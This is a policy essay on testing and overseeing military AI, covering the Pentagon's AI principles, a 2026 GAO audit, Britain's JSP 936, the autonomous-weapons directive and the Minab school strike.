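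A safety case organises this material into a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Reviewers can then challenge a particular step, such as the assumption that pilots will know when their transponder has failed. But a safety case cannot supply missing evidence, and Littlewood and Strigini concluded that even combining testing, modelling and good engineering practice could not validate the strictest targets for complex software.

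### Models that change and enemies that adapt

Machine learning makes most of this harder. Patriot's engineers could at least read the criteria that led the system to misclassify the Tornado, and tighten them. A neural network has no such list of criteria, and retraining it to correct one error may change how it responds to unrelated inputs. Strictly, each new version therefore needs its own failure-free run of trials. The Pentagon now aims to field new models within 30 days, and completing three million trials in that time would mean running more than one every second. A simulator could run them that fast, but the results would be only as good as the simulator. To catch the Karbala error, it would have had to include interference between radars.

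Browne and Bailey (2025), in *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty*, criticise the nine-level scale that the Pentagon uses to rate the maturity of new technology. A model can reach level seven, a prototype demonstrated in realistic conditions, and still fail in fog or against camouflage that was not in its training data. They propose assessing AI on five further criteria, including the quality of its data and the readiness of its users, and expect that a system may need thousands of simulated sorties or test cases. That would be clearly better than a single field demonstration. But by the rule of three, 3,000 cases without an error would show only that the error rate is below one in a thousand, and a rate close to that could still mean about 41 misidentified aircraft over 41,000 flights. Under their framework, decision-makers must still judge what error rate is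 tolerable for each mission.

A failure rate calculated from random images is unreliable when an enemy disguises vehicles. A recogniser that fails on one random image in a million could fail on every image in a battle if the enemy has found a pattern that fools it. Testers' deliberate attempts to fool the system are better evidence here than a large random sample, although they cannot give a failure rate.

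AI agents, which pursue a goal over many steps and choose their own tools and sources, may change even when nobody updates them. In June 2026 the Pentagon announced Agent Network, which will use agents to scan intelligence and present options to commanders, and promised "rigorous testing, operational evaluation and oversight". In *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026) reviewed 240 documented testing practices to see what could support such a promise. They identified eight assumptions behind established methods, including that a system behaves repeatably and that old test results still apply to it, and argue that agents weaken all eight. For example, an agent that remembers earlier sessions differs somewhat from the system that was tested. The review analysed methods and did not test any fielded system, and it leaves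 open how well operators can supervise these agents.

Richard and colleagues conclude that the available methods cannot support broad claims that such a system is reliable. They think testers could support narrower claims as the methods mature, such as that an agent stays within a defined mission or that separate software blocks certain actions while the agent runs. They also want test evidence to have a named owner and conditions under which it expires. For a system like Patriot, this could mean that approval for automatic mode lapses when the enemy introduces a new missile or when friendly air traffic is denser than in any test.

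## The Pentagon's five principles and the 2026 audit, with Britain as a comparison

The Patriot's faults lay in particular criteria, codes and radars, and engineers could have written a test for each one. The Pentagon's AI principles are much more general and apply to office software as well as to weapons. Since 2020 the department has been trying to turn them into instructions that a programme office can follow, and in October 2026 Congress's auditors reported on its progress.

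### The five principles, phrase by phrase

The Defense Innovation Board spent 15 months on the principles and consulted AI specialists, current and former defence leaders and the public. The Pentagon adopted them in February 2020 for both combat and non-combat systems (Department of Defense, *DOD Adopts 5 Principles of Artificial Intelligence Ethics*, 2020). Each principle includes at least one requirement that a system or an office could fail to meet, but also wording that makes failure hard to prove.

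| Principle | What could count as a failure | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Responsible: personnel use judgment and care, "while remaining responsible" for AI | Nobody can name the person who answers for the system | What "appropriate levels" of judgment are |
| Equitable: the department takes "deliberate steps to minimize unintended bias" | The office has no record of any steps | How much bias may remain |
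| Traceable: relevant staff understand the technology, and its methods, data sources and design are "auditable" | An inspector asks for the data sources and nobody can produce them | What an "appropriate understanding" is |
| Reliable: systems have "explicit, well-defined uses" and undergo testing within them throughout their lives | The system has no written statement of use, or nobody has tested the current version | What result the test must show |
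| Governable: people can "disengage or deactivate" a system that behaves in unintended ways | The stop control does not work | How quickly it must work, and which unintended consequences the system must detect |

When the department adopted the board's principle on bias, it dropped the reference to harm and replaced "avoid" with "minimize". "Minimize" is harder to check because an inspector would need to know how much more bias the developers could have removed.

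The reliability principle has a larger gap, because it requires testing but doesn't require the system to perform well. An office that fielded an AI system despite a failed test, as the Army did with the Patriot, could still cite the test as evidence of compliance. The principle also calls for "assurance", which ought to mean evidence good enough to justify using the system, but it sets no standard for that evidence.

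The ability to switch a system off is the easiest part to test, since an inspector can try it. But operators may not recognise a fault in time, as happened near Karbala, so a useful test would have to measure how long the operator takes to switch the system off after a fault appears. The phrase "appropriate levels", which is almost the same as the wording in the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, would need even more work before it could be tested.

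None of the five principles specifies who should test a system, what standard it must meet or what happens if it fails. A short text for an organisation of three million people could hardly include these details, because an error rate that suits a target-recognition system would be meaningless for software that sorts job applications. The principles needed more detailed documents to supplement them, so it is fairer to judge the department by what it wrote next.

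### From principles to 64 lines of effort

In May 2021 Deputy Secretary of Defense Kathleen Hicks reaffirmed the principles in a memorandum, *Implementing Responsible Artificial Intelligence in the Department of Defense*. The Department of Defense (2021) memorandum set out six priorities, the Responsible AI tenets, for putting them into practice:

- **Governance:** set up oversight and accountability in each component (a military service, command or agency) and across the department.
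- **Warfighter trust:** train users, and build a testing framework that includes real-time monitoring, measures of the algorithm's confidence and feedback from users.
- **Product and acquisition lifecycle:** develop tools and guidance for managing risk throughout the acquisition process.
- **Requirements validation:** include Responsible AI in "all applicable AI requirements".
- **Ecosystem:** work with allies, universities and industry, and promote international norms.
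- **Workforce:** recruit, train and keep people who understand Responsible AI.

The principles describe AI systems and the people who use them, while the tenets mostly describe an organisation. The tenets are therefore easier to carry out, since an office can hire staff or write guidance without first agreeing what a fair targeting system is. The department could also make progress on most of them without testing any AI system.

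Requirements validation is the important exception. In military procurement, a requirement is a written statement of what a system must do, which contractors build to and testers measure against. That makes it the natural place to set a pass mark, such as a limit on how often a recogniser may flag civilian vehicles in a given kind of terrain. If a principle is not in the requirements, the contractor has no particular reason to satisfy it and the tester has nothing to compare the results with.

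Hicks also created a Responsible AI Working Council, with members from the services, the Joint Staff, the department's lawyers, its inspector general and its office for operational testing. The council had 150 days, until October 2021, to write an implementation plan with "corresponding metrics (as applicable)". The *Responsible AI Strategy and Implementation Pathway* came out in 2022. It divided the work into 64 lines of effort, grouped them under the six tenets and assigned each to an office.

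The pathway had the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) write policy and guidance, and made the components responsible for carrying out most of it. This is sensible, because an office in the Pentagon knows little about the conditions in which a particular submarine or drone operates. But it depends on the components having people who can do the work, and on somebody noticing when they don't. One of the first lines of effort the department completed was for components to appoint or hire Responsible AI leads.

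Vocabulary caused another difficulty. *A Common Language for Responsible AI*, a paper from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, proposed that the Pentagon use terms from a draft by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal standards agency. "Governable" would become "safe" and "equitable" would become "managing bias", while the department would keep its own definitions of "responsible" and "traceable". The paper also proposed adding accuracy, robustness and several other properties that the five principles do not name. Engineers already measure accuracy, so this would probably help testers more than another set of military terms, though the Pentagon would still have to choose its own pass marks.

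### What the auditors found

The Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits federal agencies for Congress. In a report on the fiscal 2025 defence bill, senators asked it to review how the Pentagon was implementing and overseeing its Responsible AI guidance. GAO published the result on October 14, 2026, as *Artificial Intelligence: Actions and Opportunities to Implement Responsible Use in DOD* (GAO-27-107837).

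From June 12 to August 14, 2025, GAO surveyed ten Pentagon components and asked each about one use case, meaning a specific situation in which it uses AI or plans to. The components were the Army, Navy, Air Force, Space Force, Marine Corps, Special Operations Command, Cyber Command, Defense Intelligence Agency, National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency and Defense Threat Reduction Agency. The use cases included automatic target recognition and agentic AI. EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) reports most of the answers.

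| What GAO asked about | Answers from ten components |
|---|---|
| Steps to apply the governance tenet | All ten had taken at least one |
| Oversight bodies in guidance | Nine had set them up or begun to |
| Oversight activities in guidance | Seven had taken steps |
| Requirements for the use case that match the tenets | Four said there were none |
| Continuous monitoring of outputs after deployment | Seven said yes, three did not know |
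| Operational risks | Six had identified some, four had not |

The components had done best at creating committees and worst at the tasks closest to actual systems. The four cases without matching requirements are the most serious finding, since testers of those systems may have no Responsible AI standard to apply. The systems may still be safe, because a programme might limit false detections for ordinary engineering reasons without connecting that limit to the tenets. The other components' requirements may also be weak, since a respondent might have reported a match based on a vague sentence about fairness.

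It is a bad sign that three of the respondents did not know about monitoring, though they did not say there would be none. Hicks's memorandum called for real-time monitoring, and the governability principle relies on somebody noticing unintended behaviour before switching a system off. If the people responsible for a use case do not know who will watch its outputs, they cannot be sure that anyone will.

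Some components also described practical obstacles. Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026) cites a Marine Corps response that Responsible AI tools were not available in the classified environment. The military systems that most need checking are often classified, so tools available only outside that environment will miss many of them. According to an Air Force response, industry partners' proprietary models lacked transparency about their data, algorithms or characteristics. This is the closest GAO's survey came to showing that a system fell short of a principle, because traceability requires auditable methods and data sources. An office that buys a closed model may be unable to meet that requirement even if its staff are conscientious.

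### The council, the vacancies and the unfinished work

CDAO officials told GAO that the Working Council had not met from late 2024 until August 2025 because of other work, including a toolkit for generative AI and a government-wide project on managing AI risk. Officials in four components said they had problems during those months that collaboration could have helped solve. The Joint Staff had trouble coordinating its work under the 2022 pathway, and the Air Force struggled to learn what other components were doing while it designed its own oversight. The council is meeting again but has no charter setting out its responsibilities or how often it should meet. According to Bot Mutiny, GAO considers it "at risk of lapsing again".

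The CDAO's Responsible AI Division was also short of staff. A 2023 memorandum had authorised ten positions, including an AI ethicist, but the division had filled only three by February 2026. *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) also reported the shortage. CDAO officials thought they were unlikely to fill the vacancies or add staff during a restructuring. In August 2025 the Pentagon had moved the CDAO, which previously reported directly to the deputy secretary, under the Under Secretary of Defense for Research and Engineering.

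Officials counted 378 AI use cases across the department in February 2026 and told GAO that the true number was probably higher. The division has three members, so that is at least 126 cases for each. The division does not review every case, because the components are supposed to do that, but its members would struggle even to give useful advice on so many.

In April 2026, four years after the pathway appeared, CDAO records listed 29 of the 64 lines of effort as unfinished. Treating the other 35 as a score would be misleading because the lines of effort differ in importance and difficulty. Naming a Responsible AI lead counts as one, and building a testing tool might also count as one. A better measure would be how many fielded systems had changed because of the completed work.

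GAO recommended that the CDAO give the council a charter and address the division's staffing needs. The department agreed to both by email. GAO's follow-up records show mixed results from an earlier audit. The CDAO met one recommendation by creating an annual process for reviewing its AI strategy. Another, for a timetable to define and identify the department's AI workforce, was still open in September 2025, when GAO noted that the Pentagon had provided no further information. The department had only partly agreed with that recommendation and said it needed more money. The council's charter will probably be easier to complete than the staffing work because, like the strategy review, it requires a document rather than more money. GAO has also suggested that Congress consider ordering the Pentagon to carry out earlier recommendations on AI.

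### What ten cases can show

GAO did not pick its ten cases at random, and it warned that they do not represent the whole department. Even in a random sample, four out of ten would be compatible with a true share anywhere between 12% and 74%, and the uncertainty here is greater.

Hicks told the department to include Responsible AI in *all* applicable requirements, so a single applicable case without it would break the rule. Four components reported a case without matching requirements. Either those cases were not "applicable" or the department had not done what she asked. The small sample matters less for this conclusion because it doesn't depend on the rate across all 378 cases. An office could still avoid the rule by calling a case inapplicable, but the department could close that loophole by listing the exceptions and the reason for each.

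Most of the survey took place while the council was not meeting, and all of it came before a new AI strategy in January 2026. GAO updated its case summaries through March, but the survey answers describe how the department had carried out the older policy, so they cannot show whether the new strategy made things better or worse.

GAO checked whether offices, guidance and plans existed, but did not test whether any weapon met a principle. A target-recognition system with a committee, a risk register and matching requirements could still mistake lorries for missile launchers, and a system with none of these could work well.

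Congress had asked about implementation and oversight, so this is a limit of the assignment, not a mistake by the auditors. Looking at organisations first is also reasonable, because nobody can test a system properly without requirements, staff and records. A later audit could go further with the same ten cases. For the target-recognition system, auditors could ask for its written purpose, its false positive rate on civilian vehicles in the regions where forces will use it, and the date the current version was last tested. They could then watch an operator try to stop it. Even if the answers were classified, Congress could publish how many of the ten passed.

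### The January 2026 strategy

The Trump administration renamed the Department of Defense the Department of War, and on January 9, 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth issued a new strategy memorandum, *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War* (Department of War, 2026). He ordered every component of the department to help make the military an "AI-first" force and set up seven "Pace-Setting Projects", including Agent Network, a programme of AI agents for commanders.

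One passage of the strategy sets out to clarify "Responsible AI" under the slogan "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism". It forbids models with ideological "tuning" that interferes with truthful answers, and it tells the department to use models without usage policies that could limit lawful military applications. The resulting contract terms led to a dispute with Anthropic. Hegseth also told the CDAO to align all existing AI policy guidance with the strategy.

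The strategy neither mentions nor repeals the five principles, and in October 2026 GAO still described Responsible AI as the department's way of implementing them. In 2020, "responsible" described how Pentagon staff should behave when they develop and use AI, but in the 2026 passage it describes what the Pentagon will accept from suppliers. A model could satisfy both new conditions and still have no defined use, no test results and no working stop control.

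The CDAO had 90 days, until April 9, to establish benchmarks for "model objectivity" and make them a primary procurement criterion. This requirement is in some ways more testable than the 2020 principles, because it calls for a measurement, makes a specific office responsible for producing it and gives suppliers a reason to care about the result. But it is hard to decide what to measure. A tester can check a model's answers to settled factual questions, but a critic quoted in R Street Institute's *Tech leader* asked what objectivity means when a model assesses an enemy's intentions or recommends targets. Testers often can't check those answers until much later, if ever. Objectivity also covers only part of what can go wrong, since a vision model with no political slant can still fail to recognise a truck in fog.

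The strategy's clearest target is for speed. Suppliers and the CDAO must be able to deploy the latest models within 30 days of public release, and this is also a primary criterion for buying them. The target has a defined quantity that anyone can count, a pass mark and a consequence, all of which the reliability principle lacks. An official who has to choose between the two will therefore find it much easier to show success on speed.

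Hegseth also told the CDAO to rank AI projects by speed and impact, and said future funding would depend mainly on how much people use a system and on its mission impact. Mission impact could include the harm caused by errors, if the CDAO defines it that way. Usage is a poor guide to quality, because doctors in the automation-bias experiments also used a lot of wrong advice.

Hegseth listed testing, evaluation and certification among the areas where the department must remove "blockers". A monthly Barrier Removal Board can waive any requirement that does not come from statute. The five principles come from a memorandum, so the board could presumably waive requirements that rest only on them. The Under Secretary for Research and Engineering sets up the board and also oversees the CDAO, which includes the Responsible AI Division, so the same official is responsible for promoting safeguards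 and removing obstacles. This may work, but someone outside the chain of command should see which requirements the board waives and why.

### The Pentagon's case for speed

Hegseth said that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment." In AI research, alignment means how closely a system's behaviour matches what people intend. He did not define the word and may also have meant agreement between offices, but either way he was telling officials to accept more imperfection for the sake of speed.

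There is a reasonable case for this. Private companies improve their models every few months, and rival armed forces can use what those companies release. Hegseth argues that the military cannot work with models that are months or years old. Newer models are often more robust as well as more capable, so a unit that waits a year for approval may spend that year using a model that makes more mistakes. Delay can also leave soldiers with no AI help, and people misidentify targets too.

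Hegseth also expects the department to learn from use. He wants units to try systems early, give feedback within days and receive corrected versions quickly. He also wants one accountable leader for each major project. The Patriot case gives some support to learning from use, since faster cycles with more user involvement might have led the Army to fix the system's known faults before the war.

Speed was also a goal of Responsible AI from the beginning. The 2022 pathway argued that trustworthy systems would overcome hesitancy and so speed up adoption. GAO makes the same argument about the new strategy, saying that soldiers will adopt AI quickly and confidently only if the department develops it responsibly. The disagreement is over whether checks speed up adoption by building trust or slow it by taking time, and the answer probably differs from one check to another.

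Hegseth's judgment is weak because it applies equally to very different uses. An assistant that drafts routine emails can improve through trial and error, since a bad draft wastes only a few minutes, but a system that proposes targets cannot learn this way in combat without risking lives. Hegseth compares two risks but sets no risk tolerance for either, so an officer cannot use his statement to decide whether a particular error rate is too high. The judgment would be much easier to defend if it covered only errors that people can notice and reverse.

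The Pentagon is still pursuing AI testing. In early 2026, it and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence asked companies for software to evaluate AI models against benchmarks, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOW, ODNI Seek Proposals for AI Evaluation Harness & Benchmark Framework*. The software should handle AI agents, deliberate attacks and tests with a person in the loop, and should keep checking models in difficult simulated conditions. Another ExecutiveGov article describes the effort, called "Mystic Depot", as a way to try newly released models on tasks from particular missions. It should also show whether people and machines do better together than either does alone.

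This is the most promising part of the American programme for putting the principles into practice. If the benchmarks are already in place when a company releases a model, testers could run thousands of cases within the 30 days. Testing human-machine teams would also test whether operators catch the model's errors, which its accuracy doesn't measure. But the software can only produce a score, so commanders or programme offices still have to decide in advance which score is too low, and the schedule has to allow for a new model failing.

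### Britain's directive and its named officers

Britain's Ministry of Defence (MOD) took a similar approach but put more weight on naming the people responsible. In 2022 it published five principles that overlap heavily with the Pentagon's: human centricity, responsibility, understanding, bias and harm mitigation, and reliability. In November 2024 it added *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (JSP 936), a directive that gives more detailed instructions for AI across the armed forces and the ministry.

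Under the directive, each of the MOD's 17 component organisations has appointed a Responsible AI Senior Officer. These organisations include the three armed services, the nuclear weapons organisation AWE and the UK Hydrographic Office, which makes sea charts. Every year the officers must submit statements of AI ethical assurance, backed by evidence that an auditor could examine. This allows a limited test of whether each organisation has a named officer and a statement with evidence behind it.

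The officers' first public report, the UK Ministry of Defence's *Laying the Groundwork* (October 2025), is a self-assessment that the ministry wrote from statements by its own organisations. It describes the ministry's implementation of responsible AI as "formative" and says the ministry has not finished turning policy into guidance for particular uses. More than half of the organisations had introduced ethics guidance and training, and a minority were not yet using AI.

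Much of the report is harder to assess. The ministry concludes that the level of governance matches the level of AI activity, and that local arrangements are "appropriate to ethical risks held", but it publishes no measurements that would let a reader check either claim. It promises to act on "the report's recommendations", but the published version has no section listing any. GAO's counts are limited, but Congress can at least learn from them that three particular respondents could not answer a question about monitoring.

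| | United States | Britain |
|---|---|---|
| Principles | Five, adopted in 2020 | Five, published in 2022 |
| Detailed policy | Six tenets (2021) and 64 lines of effort (2022) | JSP 936 (2024) |
| People responsible | Responsible AI leads in the components | A senior officer in each of 17 organisations |
| Who assessed progress | GAO, for Congress | The ministry itself |
| Main evidence | Survey of ten use cases, interviews and CDAO records | Statements from the senior officers |
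| Published test results for a named system | None in GAO's findings | None in the officers' report |

The ministry states that the senior officers do not develop, test or certify systems either, and are not responsible for "system-level assurance". They make sure that their organisation has suitable procedures, and can delegate some of this work to specialists. The people who manage each project remain responsible for most risks, although novel, contentious or high-risk uses may need approval from very senior officials or ministers. This division of labour makes sense, because a general with hundreds of other duties could not examine every algorithm. But an officer could meet every duty of the role and a system could still kill the wrong people. An inquiry would then have to find out who had accepted the risk lower down.

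Outsiders cannot see the whole method those people use to assess the risks. The second part of *JSP 936*, a toolkit for assessing ethical risk, was not available to the public, according to a set of online cards that help MOD teams discuss the principles. The law firm Burges Salmon describes later MOD guidance that follows an AI system through its life and indicates what evidence suppliers should expect to provide. That should help companies prepare for an assessment, even if the public cannot check the outcome.

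The MOD invites criticism of its policies through an AI Ethics Advisory Panel, which it set up in 2021 with members from universities, industry and civil society. The MOD's *Minutes of 11th EAP meeting* (2025) list Richard Moyes, who runs Article 36, an organisation that campaigns to reduce harm from weapons, and the Oxford philosopher Mariarosaria Taddeo. The panel helped develop the five principles, and it reviews draft policies and real cases. It can tell the ministry that a policy is weak, which is valuable, but it only advises and does not approve systems.

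The British report also treats the trade-off between speed and safety differently from Hegseth. It describes assurance as gathering evidence and arranging it into a logical argument, much like a safety case. The ministry warns that without enough assurance, forces may use systems too soon, while they are still unsafe, or too late, and miss opportunities. It does not claim that either error is always worse, so project teams have to weigh them for each system, but it gives no numbers for doing so. In its contribution, the Army asks that governance not be "overly bureaucratic".

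Both countries are short of qualified staff. Every British statement listed a need for more qualified and experienced people, and the ministry considers this its most significant challenge. Without them, an organisation struggles to act as an "intelligent customer" that can tell a good AI product from a bad one. A senior officer there can truthfully sign a statement that the right procedures exist even if nobody on the staff can tell whether the supplier's test images resemble the places where soldiers will use the system.

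## Human judgment over force: the US autonomous-weapons directive and the Minab school strike

The Pentagon's five principles cover every kind of AI it uses. It also has an older, much more detailed rule for weapons that can choose their own targets. Directive 3000.09, from 2012, requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

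On 28 February 2026, a missile that was almost certainly American hit a primary school in Minab, in southern Iran, and killed more than 160 people. The strike is a hard case for any rule that relies on a human decision, because people apparently made the decision to strike.

### Which weapons the directive covers

The current version of the directive, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can "select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". Whether a weapon needs approval from senior officials depends mainly on who selects the target.

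| Type of weapon | Who selects the target | Is senior review required? |
|---|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous | An operator, though the weapon may track the target and home in on it | No |
| Autonomous, with an operator who can stop it | The weapon | Yes, except for certain defensive uses against equipment |
| Autonomous, without such supervision | The weapon | Yes, except for non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment |

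An operator can also select a "specific target group", such as a particular formation of enemy tanks, but a model of tank does not count as a group. A missile sent after a formation the operator has picked out is therefore semi-autonomous, while one sent to find and destroy any tank of a certain model is autonomous.

The semi-autonomous category includes weapons whose software finds possible targets, points them out and ranks those selected, provided that an operator chooses which to attack. The directive does not limit how many suggestions an operator may approve in an hour. It also excludes cyber capabilities, unarmed platforms, mines and autonomous systems "that are not weapon systems". Planning software separate from any weapon therefore seems to fall outside the directive, even if officers rely on it to choose what to strike. Tan (2026) complains in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons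 Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* that nobody can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means.

### Reviews, tests and waivers

Senior officials review an autonomous weapon twice. The under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve it before formal development. The under secretary for policy, the under secretary for acquisition, and the vice chairman must then approve it before forces field it. A substantial change to the algorithms, the intended targets or the operating environment requires a new review.

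At the first review, the officials check that the design accounts for risks to "non-targets", that there are plans for realistic testing and that lawyers have made a preliminary assessment. At the second, they check that tests covered possible enemy action, that engineers can reprogram the system quickly, and that trained operators can understand it and switch it off. The weapon must also finish an attack within the time and area its commander intended. If it cannot, it must stop or get further input from the operator.

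The testing duties apply to semi-autonomous weapons too. After a system's initial operational tests, changes to it must be tested to make sure they have not degraded critical safety features. The military service that owns the weapon must watch for changes in the design or surroundings that call for new tests. This addresses one of the problems with the Patriot, whose safety record depended on nearby radars and friendly air traffic.

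The main exemption from senior review is for supervised weapons that defend bases, ships and other crewed platforms against sudden or massed attacks. It would probably cover the Patriot's automatic mode when used against missiles. The exemption makes sense because a crew cannot consider each missile in a salvo at length, but it lets the weapons that leave people the least time for judgment skip the most senior check on that judgment. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the review for other weapons in cases of "urgent military need".

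An inspector could check much of this from records, including whether the officials signed both approvals. A programme that claims an exemption should have a document explaining why. The inspector could also ask for the test reports and training certificates, and try the stop control.

None of that would establish whether the level of human judgment was "appropriate", because the directive doesn't define the word. It requires "sufficient confidence" in the weapon without giving a confidence level, and it defines minimising failures as reducing unintended attacks to "acceptable levels". That definition is reasonable, since no weapon is free of risk, but it doesn't specify how much risk is acceptable. Under the directive, Pentagon officials must oversee the setting of "minimum thresholds of risk and reliability" and write "concrete, testable requirements" for the five AI principles. If they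 did both for each weapon, testers would have most of what they need.

### What Congress has added

The phrase about human judgment appears in both versions of the directive, the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2012) and the 2023 revision. CNAS (2023), a Washington think tank, noted that the phrase had been a "centerpiece" of the American position on autonomous weapons at the United Nations. The 2023 directive was still in force in July 2026, when Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026) reviewed what Congress had done about it in *The NDAA*.

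Congress has mostly asked for information. The defence authorisation act for fiscal 2024 requires the Pentagon to brief the defence committees within 30 days of changing the directive. The 2025 act requires annual reports until the end of 2029 on the lethal autonomous weapons that the Pentagon approves and deploys. Under section 1061 of the 2026 act, the Pentagon must also send the committees an unclassified notice within 30 days of granting a waiver. The notice must give the reason, a description of the weapon and the waiver's expected duration, and the Pentagon may put further details in a classified annex.

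The new duty is easy to test, because a late or missing notice would be a clear breach. But the notice is due after the waiver, so a weapon could be in combat for weeks before Congress learned that the weapon had skipped review. Section 1061 also does not require a notice when an office decides that its weapon is semi-autonomous and needs no review.

In June 2026, Senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed proposed putting the phrase into law. Their bill, the U.S. Senate's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026* (2026), would forbid autonomous weapons from using lethal force without "appropriate levels of human judgment". It would also ban using AI to decide on a nuclear launch. Reviews would expire after three years, and many older systems would need a new review.

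The bill tries to define "appropriate levels" but bases them on how dangerous the weapon is, without specifying what the human has to do. A weapon is at level 1 if its failure would pose little or no risk to human life, and at level 2 if the risk would be moderate or high. An operator could have an hour to decide with one level 2 weapon and two seconds with another, and both weapons could comply. The bill also keeps the exception for systems that are not weapons, although much of its text covers AI capabilities more broadly, so it is unclear whether targeting software would need a review.

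The Pentagon can rewrite a directive by itself, and its Barrier Removal Board could presumably waive parts of one. Putting the phrase into statute would protect the reviews from both kinds of change, even if the standard they apply remained vague.

### What happened in Minab

The Shajareh Tayyebeh school stood next to a naval base of Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, in a building that had once been part of the base. Just Security describes satellite images showing that, between 2013 and 2016, the building was fenced off and painted in bright colours, and playgrounds were added.

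The evidence that the missile was American is strong. Bellingcat, an open-source research group, authenticated a video of a Tomahawk cruise missile striking next to the school, and Iranian state media showed fragments of one. ProPublica pointed out that the United States is the only party to the war known to have Tomahawks. On 11 March, The New York Times (2026) reported that a preliminary military investigation had found the United States responsible, and that officers at Central Command had created the strike's coordinates from outdated data supplied by the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA).

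The Washington Post (2026) and CNN's *US strike likely hit a school in Iran due to outdated intelligence* each cited two sources who gave a similar account. All of them were anonymous, and some may have spoken to more than one outlet, so the reports cannot be treated as fully independent.

President Trump first blamed Iran, then said he wasn't certain and would accept the Pentagon's findings, according to WRTV's *Outdated intelligence blamed for US missile strike that killed 165*. In June he said, "I don't think it was us." Sky News' *Senators demand Pentagon reveals outcome of Minab school strike probe* (2026) also reports that Admiral Cooper of Central Command testified that the investigation was complex because the school was on an active Iranian missile base. His description of the site is hard to reconcile with satellite images showing that the school had been walled off from the neighbouring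 base for about ten years.

The number of deaths is less certain than the cause. OPB's *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* (2026) reported at least 165 civilian deaths. A CNN report carried by KEYT cited Iranian state media's count of 168 children and 14 adults, a total of 182. In July, after more than 120 days, the Associated Press (2026) reported that there was still no final accounting, although an American official said the military had evidence almost immediately that the site of the school had been hit.

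The investigators gave their findings to Central Command in April. An official told CNN that the command then needed more time because the failures went back years and involved several layers of possible mistakes. In a letter on 13 July, a group of senators demanded the complete investigation and an unclassified public version (Office of Senator Schiff, 2026). A Senate defence bill would withhold much of the travel money for Secretary Hegseth's office until he submits the report, according to WOKV's *Senators seek to block Hegseth travel funds until Pentagon releases report* (2026). In mid-October the Pentagon planned to withhold the report until after the November elections, according to Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (2026).

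### Ignored warnings, or a note nobody saw

The school got onto the target list because of old data, but that doesn't explain why it stayed there. According to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026), three sources told CNN that officials, for the sake of "expediency", had bypassed repeated warnings to re-verify old intelligence. The warnings were built into the Pentagon's own platform for developing targets, and the sources believed that bypassing them had contributed directly to the strike.

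A letter of 24 July from the Office of Senator Kaine (2026) refers to an analyst whose concerns "were ignored". Kaine asked why the school had stayed on the target list for years after American intelligence warned that it should come off. The Decoder, drawing on the *Los Angeles Times*, gives a somewhat different explanation. It says an analyst recorded in 2019 that the building was a school, but the note was in a tool not connected to the target database.

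The remedy depends on which account is right. If officers saw a warning and dismissed it, the Pentagon needs software that blocks a target until somebody has checked it, and consequences for anyone who bypasses the block. If the analyst's note never reached them, the Pentagon needs to connect its databases. Both failures may have occurred, since a general warning that a record is old is different from a note that a particular building is a school. Only the full investigation is likely to establish what happened.

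### The part played by AI

American forces used AI in the campaign. Palantir's Maven Smart System lets staff plan strikes in a single program, in minutes rather than hours or days, and it takes in some output from large language models, including Anthropic's Claude. But Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* reports that people familiar with the Minab strike blamed humans for it.

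Their account fits the later reports about old records, which would have misled an officer using a paper map just as badly. But it is early and its sources are unnamed, and some of them may have had reasons to defend the software. Public evidence doesn't establish whether Maven displayed the school as a target, raised its priority or made the warnings easier to skip.

AI could also have contributed indirectly by raising the number of strikes that the same staff had to check. By the White House's count, American forces struck more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* reports that critics blamed targeting errors and civilian deaths on too much reliance on AI. This is plausible, but the number of strikes alone is weak evidence for it, because the school had been on the target list for years before the war and the missile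 hit it on the first day.

A crude automatic check might have prevented the strike by catching an error that the human reviewers missed. Some targeting experts want software that compares each target with public sources such as Google Maps and sends any mismatch to a person. Semafor notes that a fair amount of public information showed a school at the site.

### How a rule about human decisions can be met by a wrong one

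A Tomahawk sent to coordinates that an officer entered is at most semi-autonomous, because a person chose the target. It needs no senior review under the directive, and its design allows the human judgment that the directive requires. If the missile flew to the coordinates entered, it worked as intended, and the error was in what people believed about the building.

The directive tries to prevent "unintended engagements", but it is debatable whether the strike was one. The term covers force against people or objects that commanders did not mean to target, and they presumably meant to hit this building but not a school. The definition also includes civilian harm beyond what the law of war allows, which would be the stronger ground for counting the strike.

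A rule that a human must make the final decision guards against a machine attacking something that nobody chose, but it does much less against bad information. The experiments on doctors found that skilled people often accept wrong advice. Reviewers of a target list may have even less chance of noticing an error than a radiologist, who can at least look at the mammogram. Semafor reported that reviewers who did not compare new satellite pictures with old ones would have had little reason to doubt that the site was military.

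A supplier's ban on autonomous weapons has the same gap. Anthropic sought such a ban on the use of Claude, and this became part of its contract dispute with the Pentagon. If an officer selected the school and approved the strike, the strike would not have breached the ban, even if Claude had repeated the outdated label. Compliance would therefore be poor evidence that Claude had played no part in the error.

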